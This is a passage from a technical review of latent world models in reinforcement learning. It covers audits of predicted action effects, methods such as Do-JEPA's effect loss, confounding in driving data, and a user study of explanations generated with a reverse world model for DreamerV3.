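The probe was weak in this test, explaining only 13–20% of the variance in the effects even on real endpoints. Perfect dynamics would have produced those same scores, so the probe's weakness doesn't explain the negative scores. Imagined states may encode speed somewhat differently from the real states on which Vakalis trained the probe. That difference would still be a problem for a planner that compares imagined states with the encoding of a real goal image.

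### Milder failures

PreJEPA trains a predictor on features from DINOv2, a frozen general-purpose image encoder. On Cheetah, its imagined effects had an $R^2$ close to zero. This is much better than −6, but the formula gives an $R^2$ close to zero at any angle when $g$ is small, so a model can get this score without correctly predicting what the actions do. PreJEPA's imagined effects were indeed much too small. All five predictors did worse than the probe on real endpoints.

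In the second task, Finger Spin, a simulated finger turns an object on a hinge, and the variable is the hinge's velocity. This task gives a clearer test because the probe explained 73–79% of the variance in the real effects. One LeWorldModel run scored −0.869, while the other two scored 0.287 and 0.367. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so a result from one trained network may not apply to another with the same design.

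Vakalis also tested LeWorldModel, PreJEPA and TD-MPC2 on a shared set of situations and found no consistent difference between the architectures. The largest TD-MPC2 model produced effects with the wrong sign in some situations and greatly exaggerated effects in others. All the models that passed the first two gates in the main tests showed a gap between their imagined effects and what the probe could read from real endpoints.

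### Why other measures miss the fault

TD-MPC2 learns partly from rewards, so accurate reward prediction might indicate accurate dynamics. Vakalis tested this on Cheetah with five released models of different sizes. Probes read several task variables from the imagined endpoint, and operator error measures how far these readings are from the real values. Agents whose models had higher operator error tended to have lower returns, with a rank correlation of −0.90. Ranking the models by return reverses their ranking by operator error, except that two neighbouring models are swapped.

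The error in predicted rewards stayed between 0.03 and 0.09 throughout. The largest model had one of the lowest reward errors but the highest operator error, and its return had collapsed. Five related models on one task can't establish a general rule, but this case shows that good reward prediction doesn't guarantee good dynamics.

LeWorldModel did well on operator error, at about 0.38 compared with 0.84 for a TD-MPC2 model trained on Cheetah alone, but it had the worst result in the three-gate audit. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other because operator error measures whole outcomes, while the audit isolates the difference an action makes.

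Suppose the animal in the two-push example had a speed of 10 before each push. The real speeds afterwards are 11 and 9, and the imagined speeds are both 12, so the mean squared error is 5. If speeds across all situations have a variance of 25, these predictions explain 80% of it. The same predictions scored −4 on the effects of the pushes. Outcomes depend mostly on the starting situation, so a model can predict them well while getting the effects of actions wrong.

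*Counterfactual World Models* adds the predicted difference between two actions to the observed outcome, so its correction depends entirely on these effects. An error that both predictions share cancels out, but an error in their difference is added to the answer. In the paper's simulators, the differences were accurate enough to be useful. Given a past event, the corrected model found an action that would have reached the goal in 35–69% of cases, compared with 14–23% for a planner that had the exact simulator but didn't use the observed outcome. With the LeWorldModel checkpoints on Cheetah, the same correction would probably add a wrong effect to a correct observation.

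Disagreement between separately trained models only partly indicates when their predictions are wrong. Among the five PreJEPA predictors, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the error in predicted features when the situations and actions came from a trained policy, but only 0.03 when the actions were random. Vakalis added a measure of distance from the training data, which slightly improved the ranking for PreJEPA but worsened it for TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel. Disagreement is therefore least reliable for unusual actions, which counterfactual questions are often about.

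### Wrong actions with lower errors

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) found a related fault in *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*. They kept the recorded states $z_t$ and $z_{t+1}$ fixed and varied only the action given to the predictor. Some nearby actions produced a lower prediction error than the action actually taken, but led to outcomes farther from the recorded one when run in the simulator. A planner with the recorded outcome as its goal would therefore prefer the wrong action.

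Some fault of this kind is to be expected in any imperfect model, because the lowest point of its error will rarely fall exactly on the recorded action. The important question is how large the false advantage is. With $E(a)$ for the prediction error under action $a$, the training method of Wang and colleagues takes one step of length $\rho$ from the recorded action $a_t$ in the direction that lowers the error fastest:

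$$\hat a_t = a_t - \rho\,\frac{\nabla_a E(a_t)}{\lVert \nabla_a E(a_t)\rVert}.$$

If the average error over a batch is lower for these alternatives than for the recorded actions, the method adds the difference to the training loss. It needs no simulator during training.

Adding the loss to LeWorldModel and to a related model, SMWM, raised planning success in all twelve comparisons. The largest gain, from 82.0% to 95.8%, was for SMWM on a navigation task with strict scoring. The other gains ranged from 0.2 to 6.2 percentage points. Wang and colleagues repeated the planning with five random seeds but used the same trained checkpoint each time, so the smaller gains could reflect variation between training runs. Better planning is also only indirect evidence that the model predicts the effects of actions correctly.

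### When actions have hidden causes

A model can also learn the wrong effect of an action because of how people or agents chose the actions in its training data. Suppose a driver keeps a car at a constant speed on hilly roads by pressing the accelerator harder on every climb, and the camera images don't show the slope. In the recordings, the car never speeds up when the driver presses harder, so a model that fits them perfectly would predict that the accelerator has no effect. This is confounding, where a hidden cause (here, the slope) influences both the action and the outcome.

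*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) identifies a problem in driving models, which is that the driver responds to something the model can't observe. An autopilot that steers using only the model's camera images avoids this problem, but its recordings may contain no hard turns. The experiments in *Counterfactual World Models* avoided both problems by drawing actions at random from the full range.

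### Training on paired rollouts

With a simulator, researchers can remove confounding from the training data directly. *Do-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, 2026) saves the simulator's complete state and runs the simulator twice from that state, once with an action $a$ and once with a reference action, usually doing nothing. As in *Look Back*, both runs use the same random numbers.

Let $z^a$ and $z^0$ be the encoded outcomes of the two branches, $\hat z^a$ and $\hat z^0$ the predictions, and $e_a$ and $e_0$ the prediction errors. The main addition to the training loss is the effect loss:

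$$\mathcal L_\Delta = \lVert (\hat z^a - \hat z^0) - (z^a - z^0) \rVert^2 = \lVert e_a - e_0 \rVert^2.$$

An ordinary loss on both branches already contains this term, since

$$\lVert e_a\rVert^2 + \lVert e_0\rVert^2 = \tfrac12\lVert e_a + e_0\rVert^2 + \tfrac12\lVert e_a - e_0\rVert^2.$$

The effect loss gives more weight to errors that differ between the branches and doesn't penalise errors they share. This helps explain why it can improve predicted effects while making predicted outcomes worse.

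Resani and Shi built a synthetic system to test whether a model can learn where an action first takes effect. The system has four objects arranged in a ring. An action pushes one object, and the effect spreads to the next. The system also has three distractor variables that the actions can't affect. In training, a hidden context links these variables to the choice of action with a correlation of 0.95, and the test data reverse the link.

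One model had to route each action into a single variable. It chose one of the three distracting variables in every test case, and the effect loss didn't change this, because later steps of the model could carry the effect to the right object from any starting point. After a further loss trained the model to route the action to wherever the two branches first differed, it found the right object in 99.95% of cases. Resani and Shi also changed a setting that controls how sharply the model chooses, so the new loss may not account for the whole improvement.

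Ranking the models by prediction error would not have put this model first. The model with the lowest error received the action globally and had no mechanism for choosing where the action enters.

### Results from images

The experiments with images compared training with the effect loss to training on the same pairs without it. In the first experiment, Resani and Shi further trained the released LeWorldModel on 10,000 pairs from the block-pushing task Push-T. The effect loss reduced the error of predicted effects in latent space by 28.4%.

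The gain was smaller in physical terms. On pairs where the block moved, the error in its predicted displacement fell by 7% but remained close to the error of predicting no movement. The true latent states contained more accurate information about the displacement than the predicted ones, much as in the Cheetah audit. On a separate test with actions drawn at random from an expert's actions, the effect loss increased the physical error by about 3%.

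Resani and Shi had chosen half of the training pairs so that the block moved, using actions aimed towards or away from it. When they trained on natural sequences of expert actions instead, the effect loss reduced the physical error by 13.5% on similar sequences and by about 5.5% on the random ones. The absolute error on the natural sequences was also much lower, at 10–12 pixels compared with 19.7 for predicting no movement. The choice of training interventions evidently matters a great deal.

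A second set of experiments used CausalWorld, where a robot finger pushes a block. In training, a visual cue with no physical effect was correlated with the outcome. The table shows how the effect loss changed the error compared with the control when both models were trained from scratch.

| Change at test time | Error in effects | Error in outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Visual cue reversed | −3.9% | +52.8% |
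| Heavier block, new friction, cue uninformative | −20.3% | +51.5% |
| Heavier block, new friction, cue reversed | −19.5% | +51.1% |

The first row tests resistance to a misleading correlation most directly. The gain there was small and appeared in only two of the benchmark's three versions, although the predicted effects became about 66% less sensitive to the cue in latent space. Adding the effect loss after ordinary training had finished avoided the large rise in outcome error and kept the change between −4% and +2%. It still reduced errors in effects by 13% when the physics changed.

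Predicting effects more accurately didn't improve planning. Further training on the Push-T pairs reduced LeWorldModel's planning success from 94% to 54% with the effect loss and to 58% without it, so most of the drop came from the retraining itself. Resani and Shi then froze the original model and trained a small added component, with a penalty for departing from the original rollouts. The new planner succeeded about as often as the original, at 87.7% compared with 87.8% over 600 episodes.

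The method needs a simulator that can restore its state exactly. The study doesn't include an audit like the one on Cheetah, so it is unknown whether the effect loss would correct effects that are too large and point the wrong way.

### Explaining an agent with an imagined past

The same models can also be used to work out what the situation would have to be for the agent to act differently, as a user wanted. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) added a reverse world model to DreamerV3. The reverse model trains on the agent's recorded experience in reverse order, so it learns to predict the previous state from the next state and the action between them.

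To explain a failure, the ordinary world model first predicts the result of the action the user wanted. The reverse model then generates a state that could have come before that result, and the decoder turns that state into an image. The user sees this image as the situation the agent needed.

Singh and colleagues tested the explanations on 70 people. Participants watched videos of an agent trying to make coffee in a modified version of the game Crafter, with a fictional recipe that could include lava. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had removed, moved or blocked an object. All participants also saw four snapshots from the video, and 37 of them saw a generated image beside each snapshot. Every participant then chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions to identify what had changed.

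| Scenario | Correct with generated images | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Essential object moved | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Essential object blocked | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Essential object removed | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All scenarios | 64.9% | 26.5% |

Participants who saw the generated images also reported more satisfaction, more trust in the agent and a lower mental workload, and took about the same time. The correct answers referred to real changes in the environment, so the participants' accuracy is indirect evidence that the images contained the relevant information. The satisfaction and trust ratings don't provide such evidence, because a convincing but false explanation could also raise them.

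The reverse model's task was unusually easy because Singh and colleagues trained each agent in a single unchanging environment so that it would fail when something moved. An image of what the agent "expected" could therefore be little more than a picture of the training environment, and participants could find the fault by spotting what had changed. The study didn't include a group that saw real snapshots from training, which would have shown whether the reverse model added anything.

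The explanation also implies that the agent would choose the desired action in the generated state. The reverse model doesn't guarantee this, because the agent might choose a different action even in a state from which the desired action would lead to the desired result. The direct test would be to rebuild the environment to match the generated image, put the agent in it and see what it does. Singh and colleagues report no such test.
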